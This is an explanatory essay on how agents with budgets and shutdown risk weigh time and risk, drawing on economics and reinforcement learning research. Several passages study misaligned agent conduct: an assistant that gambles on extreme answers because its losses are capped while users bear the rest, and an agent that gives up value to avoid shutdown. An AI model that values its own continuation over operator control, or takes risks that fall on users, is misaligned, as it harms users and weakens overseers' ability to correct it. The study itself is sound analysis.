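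The paper's closing discussion links caution to long horizons and low budgets, which fits its theorems and examples better than its conclusion elsewhere that large budgets make agents more risk-averse. Its own result on large budgets contradicts that conclusion once the budget is high enough.

By the last main theorem, an agent with a low budget near the end of the run gambles by choosing the action with the highest "optimistic" reward, which counts only the good outcomes. These rewards are 1, 9 and 9.5 for the assistant's three actions. In the last round, the theorem guarantees that the assistant chooses the extreme answer if its budget is at most 0.5, the difference between the optimistic rewards of the extreme and moderate answers. The assistant actually gambles with budgets up to 50, so the theorem accounts for only a small part of the effect.

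### A plain sum with several risk attitudes

Another example in the paper shows that these choices can be very different from ordinary caution or daring. In each round, the agent chooses between a safe coin that always pays $1 and a risky coin that wins or loses $10 with equal chances. The safe coin has the higher average payoff and never ends the game. But when the agent has $1 and one round left, it prefers the risky coin, because an even chance of finishing with $11 or nothing averages $5.50, while the safe coin would leave it with only $2.

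Now suppose that, just before the last round, the agent may choose among three budgets that all average $8.

| Budget offered | Expected final budget |
|---|---|
| $8 for certain | $9.00 |
| Even chance of $0 or $16 | $8.50 |
| Even chance of $2 or $14 | $10.50 |

The agent rejects the gamble that could end the game and accepts the one that could not. Seen alone, the first choice would look risk-averse and the second risk-seeking, but the agent's lifetime utility is additive (k = 0) in both cases. Both choices result from the rules of the game, which stop an agent that has nothing and limit how much an agent with little can lose.

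Jarne Ornia and colleagues call an agent risk-neutral when it picks the action with the highest average reward, risk-averse when it picks the one most likely to keep it running, and risk-seeking when it picks the one with the highest optimistic reward. These labels describe individual choices, and more than one can apply to the same choice. They acknowledge that the labels do not match the usual definitions, which are based on the curvature of utility. An agent that is risk-seeking in their sense can be temporally risk-neutral, in which case it would be indifferent in Richard's test between sequences of rewards that it actually receives.

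A similar combination appears in research on poverty. Some theories predict that poor people avoid risk because they cannot afford a loss, and others that they take risks because they have little left to lose. *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking* reports evidence of both from the UK and France. It interprets this evidence with a "desperation threshold" model, in which well-being drops steeply as resources run short and then levels out at the bottom. People just above the drop have a reason to protect what they have, while people below it have a reason to gamble. In that model the drop is part of the utility function, whereas in the survival bandit a similar pattern results from the termination rules.

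### Do language models make the same choices?

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave the coin game to five language models from 2024 and 2025. Each started with $1 and chose its first coin in a game of three or ten rounds. In the three-round game, the expected final budget is $6.88 when starting with the risky coin and $6.50 when starting with the safe coin. Over ten rounds, always choosing the safe coin guarantees $11, while starting with the risky coin and then playing safe averages $10.

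In the short game, three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the risky coin when allowed to reason at length and the safe coin when told to limit their reasoning. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which do not reason at length before answering, chose the safe coin. All five models chose the safe coin in the ten-round game.

This pattern fits the theory that limited liability makes risks attractive only to agents that work out its consequences, but the evidence is limited. The paper presents the tests as qualitative and reports no statistics. In the published answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro also capped its loss at its budget in the short game but counted the full $10 in the long one. If it had counted the full loss in the short game, it would have chosen the safe coin there too. Its different choices in the two games therefore don't show that it was responding to the horizon.

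### Remedies

Gambling on limited liability becomes a problem when someone else bears the rest of the loss. In this model, a larger penalty for the bad outcome does not solve it. An assistant with a budget of 10 loses only 10 whether the score for a very dissatisfied user is −100 or −1,000.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues recommend rewarding an alternative instead. They consider a designer who can adjust the rewards for outcomes but not for actions. They prove that this designer can steer the agent away from a bad outcome if some other action shares no possible outcomes with the actions that might cause the bad one. Asking for detail meets this condition because it always leaves the user neutral. In the last round, with a budget of 10, adding slightly more than 8 to the reward for a neutral user is enough.

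In this example, the remedy leaves the user much worse off, with a question worth 1 instead of a moderate answer worth 7 on average. Increasing the assistant's reward for satisfied users would not help, because the extreme answer satisfies users more often. A small positive reward for dissatisfied users would make the assistant choose the moderate answer, but it would also reward the assistant for failing.

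The cap on losses is less natural for a software agent than for a bankrupt firm. A designer who controls the score can record the full −100 in the final round even though the conversation is over. The last-round values then return to 7 and 4.5, and the assistant gives the moderate answer. The designer can do this unless the agent's reward is itself a resource that cannot fall below zero.

A different mismatch arises when the agent plans over fewer rounds than its principal (the person it works for) cares about. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest lengthening the agent's horizon, and estimate that the extra rounds needed are roughly proportional to the value of the run divided by the survival advantage of the safer action. If that action is only slightly safer, the agent may have to plan much further ahead, which takes more computation. Too long a horizon can also make an agent with a low budget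 more cautious than its principal would like. The model assumes that the agent knows every probability and depends on a single resource, so the estimate is more useful for deciding which way to adjust the horizon than for setting its exact length.

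## Can choices reveal whether an agent discounts the future or dislikes lifetime risk?

An agent that prefers ten certain periods to an even chance of zero or 20 may discount later periods, or it may be averse to risk over its lifetime. If every period has the same value, its choices between run lengths cannot show which. When value arrives at a constant rate v, a run of length T is worth

v(1 − exp(−ρT))/ρ

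to an additive agent that discounts at rate ρ, and

(1 − exp(−kvT))/k

to an exponential agent that does not discount. If kv = ρ, these are the same function of T, so the two agents rank all lotteries over length identically, whatever the hazard. The earlier agent with β = 0.9, for example, has a ρ of 0.105. It found an even chance of zero or 20 periods as good as 5.5 certain ones. An exponential agent with k = 0.105 and a period value of 1 gives the same answer.

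The two agents' answers no longer match if v, the value of each period, changes. When v doubles, the discounting agent's answer is still 5.5, because the value of every run doubles too, but the exponential agent's answer falls to 3.2. Changing v does not expose every risk-averse agent, because one whose lifetime utility is the square root of its total value finds the gamble as good as five certain periods at any v.

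### Matching a discounter under one hazard

Lifetime risk aversion can reproduce other kinds of discounting besides exponential. Bommier showed in 2006 that if aversion to length risk declines hyperbolically, the result is approximately hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate falls with delay.

Bommier's 2007 working paper goes further. Suppose the hazard is always positive and the agent cannot change it. Then for any additive agent whose rate of time preference is never negative, there is an agent with no time preference that ranks plans in almost the same way. This second agent applies some increasing function φ to its total value, and we can make the difference between the two agents' rankings as small as we like.

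The proof constructs this look-alike agent. The additive agent puts weight α(t) on value at time t, so it maximises ∫ S(t)α(t)v(t) dt, where S(t) is the probability of surviving to t. The look-alike gains 1 per unit of time for running, plus a small fraction ε of v(t). Its accumulated total at time t is therefore close to t, so the total indicates how much time has passed.

An extra unit of value at time t adds about φ′(T) to the look-alike's utility in every run that ends at a later date T. If d(T) is the probability density of the end date, the unit is worth ∫ d(T)φ′(T) dT, taken over all T after t. The two agents agree if this equals S(t)α(t) at every t. Differentiating both sides gives the φ that is needed:

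φ′(t) = α(t) − α′(t)/μ(t).

If the discount rate ρ and the hazard are both constant, φ′ is proportional to exp(−ρt), which is the exponential form with k = ρ. If the hazard rises instead, φ is still concave, so the look-alike is temporally risk-averse, but the shape of φ depends on the hazard. A look-alike built for one pattern of hazards will generally stop matching the discounting agent under another.

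Additive agents cannot reproduce temporal risk aversion in the same way. An exponential agent's trade-off between two dates depends on what it gains at other dates, while the trade-off of an additive agent, or any limit of additive agents, does not. Suppose k and the hazard are both 0.1, and an exponential agent earns 1 per unit of time. It will wait one unit of time for a small bonus only if waiting makes the bonus at least 22% larger. If it earns 5 per unit of time, the bonus must grow by at least 82%, because the agent will already have a much larger total when the bonus arrives. An additive agent with ρ = 0.1 requires 22% growth in both cases.

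Choices under a single hazard can therefore be evidence against discounting, but never evidence for it over every form of lifetime risk aversion. Bommier draws this conclusion about data on people's saving and spending. It applies to the family of φ functions as a whole, but an observer who already knows that the agent's φ is exponential, and what its period values are, can rule out particular values of k.

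### Pairing good and bad periods

Richard's test directly distinguishes discounting from temporal risk aversion if the agent is certain to run through both periods. A discounting agent is indifferent between the mixed and matched lotteries, whatever its discount rate, while a temporally risk-averse agent chooses the mixed one.

The size of the stakes matters. Suppose an exponential agent has k = 0.1 and the low outcome is worth zero. If the high outcome is worth 1, the agent finds the matched lottery as good as a sure total of 0.95, so it would give up only 5% of its average gain to avoid the correlation. If the high outcome is worth 10, it finds the lottery as good as a sure total of 5.7 and would give up 43%.

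Small stakes can therefore hide temporal risk aversion. The look-alike agent gets almost all its value from running at all, so it is nearly indifferent between lotteries over the small remainder. Its aversion appears only in lotteries over how long it runs. If an agent clearly prefers the mixed lottery, that is evidence of temporal risk aversion, but near-indifference is weak evidence of discounting unless the stakes are large compared with what the agent gains from continuing to run.

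### Changing the hazard

An additive agent's discount rate at time t is μ(t) + ρ. For an exponential agent, Bommier's formula reduces to

μ(t)/m(t),

where m(t) is the expectation of exp(−kF) and F is the value still to come if the agent survives t. A higher hazard today raises this rate in proportion. A higher hazard later lowers it, because the agent then has less future to lose.

Bommier treats taking good things early as insurance against a life that is both short and poor. This insurance is more useful when death is likely soon or would cut off a long future. A fall in death rates at all ages can therefore make a risk-averse person more or less patient, depending on the ages at which rates fall most.

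To show the size of the effect, Bommier imagined 30-year-old Americans who discounted the future at 4% a year in 1937. He set the parameters of three models to produce that discount rate, given 1937 death rates and a constant quality of life. He then substituted the death rates for each later year up to 2000, leaving preferences unchanged.

| Model | Fall in discount rate, 1937–1960 |
|---|---|
| Additive | 0.25 percentage points |
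| Exponential | 1.74 percentage points |
| Power function of the total | 1.93 percentage points |

The additive model's discount rate falls only as much as the death rate at age 30, but the exponential model's falls seven times as much. After 1960, the death rate at age 30 declined slowly while life expectancy kept rising, and the exponential model's discount rate rose slightly.

Such differences would affect saving. Bommier also modelled a worker who earns $20,000 a year between ages 20 and 60 and can save at 3% interest. Replacing 1950 death rates with those of 2000 raises the worker's wealth at retirement by 14% in the additive model and 26% in the exponential one. In a model of a whole economy, falling mortality between 1900 and 2000 lowers the interest rate by 0.79 percentage points with additive preferences and 2.33 with risk-averse ones. Real interest rates did decline, but estimates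 of the trend range from about 1.6 to 3.5 points per century with wide margins of error, so they don't establish which preferences people have.

Another test is to compare groups. Bommier cites a study by Lawrance that found lower discount rates among richer, better-educated and white American households. Warner and Pleeter, who studied US service members choosing between a lump sum and a pension, found higher rates among men, black people, and people with less education or income. The groups with higher discount rates also have higher mortality, as the risk-averse model predicts. In the additive model, mortality can explain a gap of only a fraction of a percentage point, while Lawrance found gaps of several points. But poorer people may find it harder to borrow, which would make them look impatient under either model. Bommier does not think this evidence is enough to abandon time preference.

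An operator running this test on a software agent has to choose the new hazard carefully. The table compares the discount rates of an additive agent with ρ = 0.1 and an exponential agent with k = 0.1, both earning 1 per unit of time.

| Shutdown hazard | Additive | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, no time limit | 20% | 20% |
| 0.05, no time limit | 15% | 15% |
| 0.1, certain stop after ten units of time | 20% | 17.6% |
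| 0.05, certain stop after ten units of time | 15% | 10.4% |
| None, certain stop after ten units of time | 10% | 0% |

Replacing one constant hazard with another does not distinguish the agents, because both agents' discount rates change by exactly the same amount. If the hazard is halved, for example, the exponential agent is half as likely to lose its future at any moment but has more future to lose, and its rate falls exactly as much as the additive agent's. Bommier's exercise found a large difference between them because human death rates rise with age and fell unevenly. For a software agent, the clearest comparison is a guaranteed run with a known end, where the discounting agent still wants its gains early and the exponential agent does not care when they come.

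### Paying to survive

Even under a single constant hazard, the two agents can differ in how much they will give up to avoid shutdown. If μ, ρ and k are all 0.1 and v is 1, both agents discount small bonuses at 20% and assign a utility of 5 to their remaining run. But the discounting agent will give up 5 units of value per unit of immediate shutdown risk, while the exponential agent will give up 10.

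This is because giving up a unit of value now lowers the two agents' utility by different amounts. The discounting agent loses 1. The exponential agent loses an average of 0.5 over all run lengths, because it loses much less in long runs, where its total will be high anyway. Dividing 5 by 0.5 gives 10. In Bommier's general formula for the value of life, the same correction appears as an extra factor equal to the discount rate divided by the hazard, here 0.2/0.1 = 2.

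For this test, the observer must know how much the agent values a running period compared with being off. A discounting agent with a period value of 2 would also give up 10. An observer who sees only choices between plans under a fixed hazard cannot recover the additive agent's period value, because adding a constant to every period changes none of those choices.

Varying the time left avoids the problem. Suppose the run ends at a known time, and the only risk before then is a single immediate one.

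| Certain time left | Additive, ρ = 0.1 | Exponential, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 63.9 |

If an agent adds up equal period values and does not prefer later ones, four times as much remaining time is worth at most four times as much to it. The additive agent's payment rises by a factor of 2.2, while the exponential agent's rises by a factor of almost ten. Doubling the period value would double both of the additive agent's payments, so their ratio would stay the same.

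The human version of this test is based on how the value of a statistical life changes with age. The wage data that Bommier and Villeneuve used favoured the risk-averse model, but Bommier considers the approach inconclusive for now because empirical studies disagree about that change.

### Do people dislike risk about the length of life?

For *Evidence on individual preferences for longevity risk*, Delprat, Leroux and Michaud surveyed 1,425 US residents aged 40 to 60 from the RAND American Life Panel, an internet panel, in February 2012. Respondents could choose to live to 80 for certain, choose an even chance of living to 70 or 90, or say they were indifferent. They were told to assume that their health and standard of living would stay the same however long they lived. A later question widened the gamble to 65 or 95.

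| Gamble offered instead of living to 80 | Chose certainty | Chose the gamble | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 or 90 | 38.2% | 35.4% | 26.5% |
| 65 or 95 | 59.2% | 19.1% | 21.7% |

The survey is strong evidence against neutrality to length risk, since only about a quarter of respondents were indifferent. It is much weaker evidence against discounting, because it asked people to imagine a constant quality of life, and in that case discounting and temporal risk aversion predict the same choices. For example, someone who finds living to 77 as good as the gamble between 70 and 90 could have a kv of about 0.06 or a discount rate of about 6% a year.

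The people who chose the gamble are harder to explain with the additive model, because an additive agent that discounts at a positive rate and wants to go on living would always choose certainty. Delprat and colleagues make this point and add that richer respondents chose certainty more often. In the first question, 45% of those with incomes above $50,000 chose it, compared with 25% of those with incomes below $25,000. Other studies find that richer people are more patient, which alone would make them less inclined to choose certainty. The exponential form predicts the observed pattern if higher income makes each year more valuable, although people with different incomes also differ in many other ways.

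The exponential form also has trouble explaining these answers, because an agent with a fixed k is averse to both gambles, drawn to both or indifferent to both. The share of people choosing the gamble fell by 16 percentage points when its range widened, so at least 16% of people changed their attitude. Dying at 65 may have seemed unacceptable to people who could tolerate dying at 70. The choices were also necessarily hypothetical.

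### What do experiments on timing show?

The results of experiments on timing risk count against both explanations, so they do not help to choose between them. Mu and colleagues note that many subjects avoid rewards that arrive at random dates, although expected discounted utility predicts that they will seek them. An exponential agent under a constant hazard should seek them too, because its valuation is convex in the reward's date T, like the discounting agent's. If it earns v per unit of time while it waits, it values the reward in proportion to exp(−(μ + kv)T).

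Another possibility is that people treat a promised reward as something that might never arrive. In *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices*, Chan and Toyoizumi (2025) assume that a delayed reward has a constant chance of disappearing at each step before delivery. On its own, this assumption makes the conflict with the evidence worse, because a reward delivered early can no longer be lost. They therefore add a penalty for the bad surprises a person anticipates, including learning that the reward will come late. Their model reproduces the direction of the experimental results, but does so by abandoning the expectation of a fixed lifetime utility.

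They also argue that expected-utility models must favour timing risk because any bounded, decreasing discount factor is convex. The discount factor is convex under a constant hazard, but not in general. If a run is certain to end at date 10, an agent that does not discount prefers a reward at date 8 to an even chance of receiving it at date 4 or date 12, since it would not be running at date 12. An experimenter who finds an agent averse to timing risk should first check whether it expects a deadline.

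### What do experiments on correlation show?

The best human evidence for separating discounting from temporal risk aversion comes from Richard's test. Andersen and colleagues ran it in Denmark in September and October 2009 with 413 adults chosen to represent the population. Each made 40 choices between two lotteries that paid on two dates. The first lottery always paid a large amount on one date and a small amount on the other, while the second paid either large amounts on both dates or small amounts on both. Large amounts ranged from 2,000 to 4,500 kroner, small ones from 50 to 250, and the dates were between two weeks and a year apart.

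These choices depend on how people value extra money at a single date, how much they discount the future, and how they feel about risk to the total. The same subjects therefore also chose between lotteries paid immediately and between guaranteed payments at different dates. The lottery choices reveal the curvature of utility within a date, and once that is known, the choices between guaranteed payments reveal the discount rate.

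Andersen and colleagues estimated a discount rate of 11.4% a year together with temporal risk aversion. When they used an additive model, the estimate fell to 7.7%. As described earlier, the additive model overstated the curvature within each date. With more curvature, the extra money from waiting adds less utility, so less discounting is enough to explain why people refuse to wait. Leaving out temporal risk aversion can therefore lower an estimated discount rate as well as raise it.

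The estimates imply that people facing an even chance of receiving 3,850 kroner at both dates or 100 at both would give up 1,522 kroner in total over the two dates to avoid the risk. Aversion to correlation accounts for 612 kroner of this. Replacing exponential discounting with other forms hardly changed the estimated aversion, and allowing people to misweigh probabilities increased it.

Rohde and Yu used a method that does not assume a particular utility function. They asked 256 students in Rotterdam how much money today they would value as much as a lottery paying €5 or €10 at each of two dates, which were four or 23 weeks apart. In different versions of the lottery, the two payments were always equal, always different or independent. Each student received real money for one randomly chosen decision. On average, students valued the lottery with different payments more than the one with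 equal payments. The difference was 6–8% of the value of the independent version.

Subjects varied a good deal around the average. When Rohde and Yu classified them by their answers over three pairs of dates, only 5% both disliked positive correlation and liked negative correlation. Rohde and Yu also report that in an earlier experiment by Ebert and van de Kuilen, where subjects had to choose directly between the two kinds of lottery, they made the correlation-averse choice in 1.92 cases out of three on average. The comparable figure in Rohde and Yu's own experiment was 1.24. Part of the gap is because the earlier subjects could not express indifference.

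Choices about such small payments probably don't reveal anything about whole lives. An exponential agent that gave up about €1 to avoid the correlation in the student lottery would value an even chance of €1,000 or nothing at only about €10, and few people are that cautious. The students' choices show that they don't simply add up the value of each date, but we can't use those choices to estimate k for decisions about survival.

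### An agent observed under one shutdown rate

An operator who observes an agent under only one shutdown rate, like an economist who studies people with the same mortality, may be unable to tell why it discounts the future. Suppose the agent earns 1 per unit of time, faces a constant hazard of 0.1 and discounts small bonuses at 20%. It might have a pure time discount rate of ρ = 0.1, have an exponential utility with k = 0.1, or be neutral but wrongly believe the hazard is 0.2. The operator could try to separate these explanations by guaranteeing the agent a run of ten units of time, except for a small immediate risk that it can pay to remove.

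| | Discounts, ρ = 0.1 | Exponential, k = 0.1 | Neutral, believes hazard is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate under the usual hazard | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Payment per unit of risk, usual hazard | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Discount rate in the guaranteed run | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Payment per unit of risk, guaranteed run | 6.3 | 17.2 | 10 |

If the operator assumes that an exponential agent discounts, the operator will expect it to give up 6.3 to avoid shutdown in the guaranteed run, but it will give up 17.2. Checking predictions of how the agent schedules its work under the usual hazard would not have revealed the error, because the error doesn't affect those predictions.

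Operators, unlike economists, can give copies of the same agent different shutdown schedules and compare their choices. The comparison works only if each copy believes its schedule. An agent that learned its behaviour under one hazard may keep acting as if that hazard still applied. An exponential agent that did so would still discount at 20% in the guaranteed run, where the operator could easily mistake it for a discounter.

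## Can a reward function give a learning agent these preferences?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. Because this objective is a sum, the agent is indifferent in Richard's test, whatever the discount factor.

A reward normally depends only on the agent's current state and action, but an agent that is averse to lifetime risk cares about the total over its lifetime. A designer may therefore not be able to produce this attitude to risk just by changing the rewards.

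### What rewards for single steps cannot express

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a designer cannot, in general, replace one reward function with another so that the new total reward is a curved function of the old one. If two reward functions rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one total is the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. This rescaling does not change the agent's attitude to risk. The theorem therefore rules out exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic utilities of the total.

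For example, suppose a step can be worth 0, 1 or 2, and the discount factor is 0.5. An agent that gains 1 at every step has a discounted total of 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, and so does an agent that gains 2 at the first step and nothing afterwards.

Suppose new rewards r(0), r(1) and r(2) replace the three values and keep the same ranking. The first sequence is then worth 2r(1), and the second is worth r(2) + r(0), because the weights on all the later steps add up to 1. The two sequences must still tie, so r(1) must be halfway between r(0) and r(2), which means r cannot be curved.

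The general proof shows that ties like this exist for any set of steps. An agent can give one kind of step any share of the total discounted weight by mixing it with another kind in the right pattern. A discount factor of at least 0.5 guarantees that the pattern exists, just as every number between 0 and 1 has a binary expansion. With a lower factor, which designers rarely use, some shares are impossible, and Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem still holds.

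Skalse and Abate also offer the intuition that a risk-averse agent may need to know what it has already earned, whereas step-by-step rewards always allow a best policy (a rule for choosing actions) that ignores the past. This intuition applies to an agent with utility √S, but not to the undiscounted exponential agent, whose past value cancels out of every decision. Step-by-step rewards still cannot express the exponential agent's preferences, because that agent is not indifferent in Richard's test.

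### Rewards that work in one environment

The theorem covers every conceivable sequence of steps, including those that a given environment makes impossible. Within one environment, a designer can sometimes get the right choices with ordinary rewards.

In the earlier choice between fast and safe work, for example, an exponential agent with k = 0.5 chose the safe plan. An additive agent makes the same choice if its reward for each period is (1 − exp(−kv))/k instead of v.

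The same rewards fail in another environment. Suppose the agent is certain to survive and can gain 3 in one period or 1 in each of three periods. Both options give a total of 3, so the exponential agent is indifferent. The additive agent with transformed rewards values the first at 1.55 and the second at 2.36, so it would accept a smaller total to spread its gains out.

A designer who already knows the best policy can also reward it directly. Skalse and Abate point out that if a policy picks one fixed action in each state, a reward of 0 for those actions and −1 for all others makes it optimal. But the designer must then find that policy before training starts. The reward also doesn't reliably rank imperfect policies, which matters because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best one.

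The limitation also affects rewards learned from people. Most methods for inferring a reward from human choices produce one that depends only on the current step. If the people are averse to risk over the lifetime total, such a reward can't match their preferences, however much data is available.

### Adding the running total to the state

Skalse and Abate describe an exception to their theorem for environments shaped like a tree, where only one history leads to each state. The state then determines everything the agent has earned, so the designer can apply any transformation to the total.

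A designer can get the same freedom elsewhere by adding the running total to the state. If the agent has earned P and now gains v, it receives the reward

φ(P + v) − φ(P).

These rewards add up to φ(S) − φ(0) over the whole run, because the intermediate terms cancel. A standard learning algorithm that maximises their undiscounted sum therefore maximises the expectation of φ(S). With the exponential form, k = 0.1 and each period worth 1, the reward is 0.95 in the first period, 0.86 in the second and 0.39 in the tenth.

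The designer could instead give the agent a single reward of φ(S) when the run ends. It would have the same preferences but would have to learn from one delayed signal.

The main drawback is that the number of states grows. Suppose an environment has 1,000 states and a run lasts up to 100 periods, each worth a whole number from 0 to 10. There are 1,001 possible totals, and each combination of an original state and a total counts as a separate state, so a table with one entry per state grows from 1,000 entries to about a million.

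Discounting makes the number of possible totals grow much faster. If each of 20 periods is worth 0 or 1, the undiscounted sum can take 21 values, but with a discount factor of 0.9 every sequence of 0s and 1s gives a different total, so there are more than a million. In practice, the algorithm has to round the total or use a neural network that generalises across totals.

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, bound the loss from such approximations for a family of objectives that includes exponential utility and conditional value at risk. Their algorithm tracks the total, which they call the "stock", and also searches a grid of possible starting totals. If one more unit of value changes utility by at most L, the loss is at most

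2L × (the discounted sum of the errors made at each step) + (1 + L)δ/2,

where δ is the spacing of the grid. With L = 1 and a spacing of 0.1, the grid adds at most 0.1 to the loss. Errors in estimating the distribution of future value are harder to control, since they accumulate over the run.

### Multiplying rewards instead

The exponential form avoids the larger state because exp(−kS) is a product with one factor, exp(−kv), for each period. Baier and colleagues use this to turn risk-averse planning into the problem of minimising an expected product. Let m(s) be the lowest expected product the agent can achieve from state s. Then

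m(s) = minimum over actions a of exp(−kv) × Σ P(s′) · m(s′),

where v and the probabilities P(s′) of the next states depend on s and a, and m = 1 after shutdown. The agent needs one number per state, as it would with a sum.

Multiplication can still make the computation harder. A planner can find the best expected sum in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. For products, Baier and colleagues prove only that the memory needed grows this slowly, so the time could grow exponentially. The hard step is comparing enormous whole numbers written as products of powers, because nobody has proved that a fast method always works.

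Shutdown removes this difficulty. Baier and colleagues prove that polynomial time is enough if the agent is certain to end up in an absorbing state (one it never leaves) whatever it does. This condition holds if the shutdown hazard is above some fixed positive level in every state.

Their results assume that each factor is a ratio of whole numbers, which exp(−0.1) is not. A designer can satisfy the assumption by using whole-number period values and a factor such as 0.9 per unit of value, which corresponds to k ≈ 0.105.

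Products also cause numerical problems in long runs. With k = 0.1, a total of 10,000 gives a factor of exp(−1,000), which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. Using logarithms solves this but makes learning from samples harder.

### When can a discount factor stand for shutdown?

The comparison by Su and colleagues showed that a reward function can give a learning agent these preferences only if the agent is risk-neutral. For any other exponential agent, the size of the error depends on k.

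Suppose the agent gains 1 in each period it survives and has a 10% chance of being shut down each period. If the model includes shutdown as a real event, the certainty equivalent of the run equals the agent's stopping threshold in the burglar problem. If the designer instead represents shutdown with a discount factor of 0.9, the total is 9 with certainty for every k.

| k | Real shutdown | Discount factor of 0.9 |
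|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.0 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 6.2 | 9 |
| 0 | 9 | 9 |
| −0.05 | 12.4 | 9 |

The difference can reverse a decision. If an operator offers a guaranteed 7 units for stopping immediately, an agent with k = 0.1 accepts when its model includes shutdown but refuses when the model includes only discounting.

The designer can fix this by adding an "off" state that the agent enters with probability h in each period and never leaves. Training then requires more runs, because only about one in eight lasts 20 periods. The shortage of long runs affects a risk-seeking agent most, since its valuation depends heavily on them.

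### Risk aversion that fades

A designer may want discounting for its own sake, for example because users value quick results. If the designer applies the exponential to the discounted total, v₁ + βv₂ + β²v₃ + …, the agent's risk aversion fades with time, so the best policy can change even if the environment doesn't. At β = 0.9, a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.5 falls to 0.17 after ten periods.

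*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) works through an example that Stratton Jaquette published in 1976. In it, an agent with k = 1 and β = 0.5 chooses between two gambles every other period.

- The risky gamble pays nothing now and has an even chance of paying 8 or nothing in the next period.
- The safe gamble pays 1 now and has a 10% chance of paying 8 in the next period.

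The risky gamble pays 4 or 0, with an average of 2, and the safe one pays 5 or 1, with an average of 1.4. These values are discounted to the date of the choice. The table gives the certainty equivalents at each date.

| Choice | Coefficient in force | Safe gamble | Risky gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| Second | 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.52 |
| Third | 0.06 | 1.36 | 1.88 |

The best plan is to take the safe gamble first and the risky one every time after that. But an agent that makes a new plan at each choice, always starting with k = 1, will take the safe gamble every time while planning to take the risky one next time. This decision problem is therefore not time-consistent in Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz's sense, which requires that the original plan still be the best one when the agent solves the problem again later.

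Adding a clock to the state restores consistency. For a general utility function, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz add both the running total and the current discount weight to the state. The exponential agent needs only the weight, because its past total cancels out. Jaquette proved that with finitely many states the best policy eventually stops changing, so the agent needs only a finite number of decision rules.

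Moghimi and colleagues show that the agent's ranking of actions approaches that of a risk-neutral agent, and calculate how much it loses by switching to the risk-neutral policy after T periods. With exponential utility, the loss in certainty equivalent is at most

kR²D²/8,

where R is the range of possible rewards in a period and D is the sum of the discount weights from T onwards. With k = 0.5, β = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.76 for a switch after ten periods, 0.09 after 20 and 0.01 after 30. The largest possible total is 10, so a clock that runs for 20 or 30 periods is enough.

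The fading makes sense when viewed from the start of the run, because discounting makes the amounts at stake in distant gambles tiny. An operator who supervises the agent in period 30 may disagree, because the agent will then accept gambles that it would have refused at the start, even though it faces the same prospects.

### Keeping the coefficient fixed

In 1975, Evan Porteus proposed a recursion that uses the same coefficient in every period. It is the risk-sensitive form introduced earlier, which discounts the certainty equivalent of the future. It belongs to a wider class of recursive preferences that David Kreps and Porteus described in 1978. An agent using this recursion can follow one unchanging policy and has no reason to abandon its plans.

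In Jaquette's example, the recursive agent always takes the safe gamble. It evaluates the uncertain payment of 8 or nothing at full size and then discounts the result. The agent that applies the exponential to the discounted total evaluates a payment of 4 or nothing instead, and the risk counts less against this smaller gamble.

| Policy | Exponential of the discounted total | Recursive value |
|---|---|---|
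| Safe first, then always risky | 1.64 | 1.17 |
| Always safe | 1.53 | 1.40 |

Both columns are certainty equivalents. The best policy differs between the two criteria, so an algorithm that finds it for one may not find it for the other.

The recursive agent also prefers to learn outcomes early, a preference that Stanca weighs against correlation aversion. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent with k = 0.5 and β = 0.9 receives 10 or nothing after ten periods. The recursive agent finds this prospect as good as 1.06 units now if the toss takes place immediately, but only 0.48 if it takes place just before payment. The agent would therefore give up more than half the prospect's value to learn the result early, even if it could do nothing with the information. An agent that applies the exponential to its discounted total values the prospect at 1.06 units in both cases.

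### How far apart are the two criteria?

A risk-averse agent's original objective is to minimise the expectation of exp(−kS), where S is now the discounted total. Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* that the best policy under the recursion minimises an upper bound on this expectation, among policies that do not change over time.

Minimising an upper bound need not minimise the quantity itself. Naskar, Vivek and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning*, report that the two criteria can rank unchanging policies differently, but that the gap between their best values is at most

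K(1 − β)

under certain conditions. Rewards must not be negative, and every policy must eventually lead to an absorbing state. K is the longest average time to reach that state under any policy.

An agent that always faces some risk of shutdown meets the second condition. If its hazard is never below h, then K is at most 1/h, and the bound becomes (1 − β)/h. When h = 0.1, the bound is 0.01 for β = 0.999, 0.1 for β = 0.99 and 1 for β = 0.9. A bound of 1 is uninformative, because the expectation of exp(−kS) always lies between 0 and 1 when rewards are not negative. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the agent's discount rate, 1 − β, is much smaller than h.

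The gap can be far smaller than the bound. For an agent with k = 0.5 and β = 0.9 that gains 1 in each period it survives and faces a 10% hazard, the expectation of exp(−kS) is 0.244, and the recursion gives 0.265. The corresponding certainty equivalents are 2.82 and 2.65, a difference of about 6%. This agent has no choices to make, so the example shows only how far apart the values are. Jaquette's example shows that the criteria can also lead to different choices.

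The bound also applies only to comparisons between policies that never change. The best policy for the original objective may have to change over time, and the recursive agent could fall further short of that policy.

### Learning from experience

An agent that does not know the probabilities in its environment has to estimate values from the transitions it observes. This is awkward because the recursion takes the logarithm of an average. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10, and k = 0.1. The correct certainty equivalent is 3.8. But if the agent applies the exponential and then the logarithm to one observed outcome, it gets that outcome back. Averaging many such results gives 5, the risk-neutral value.

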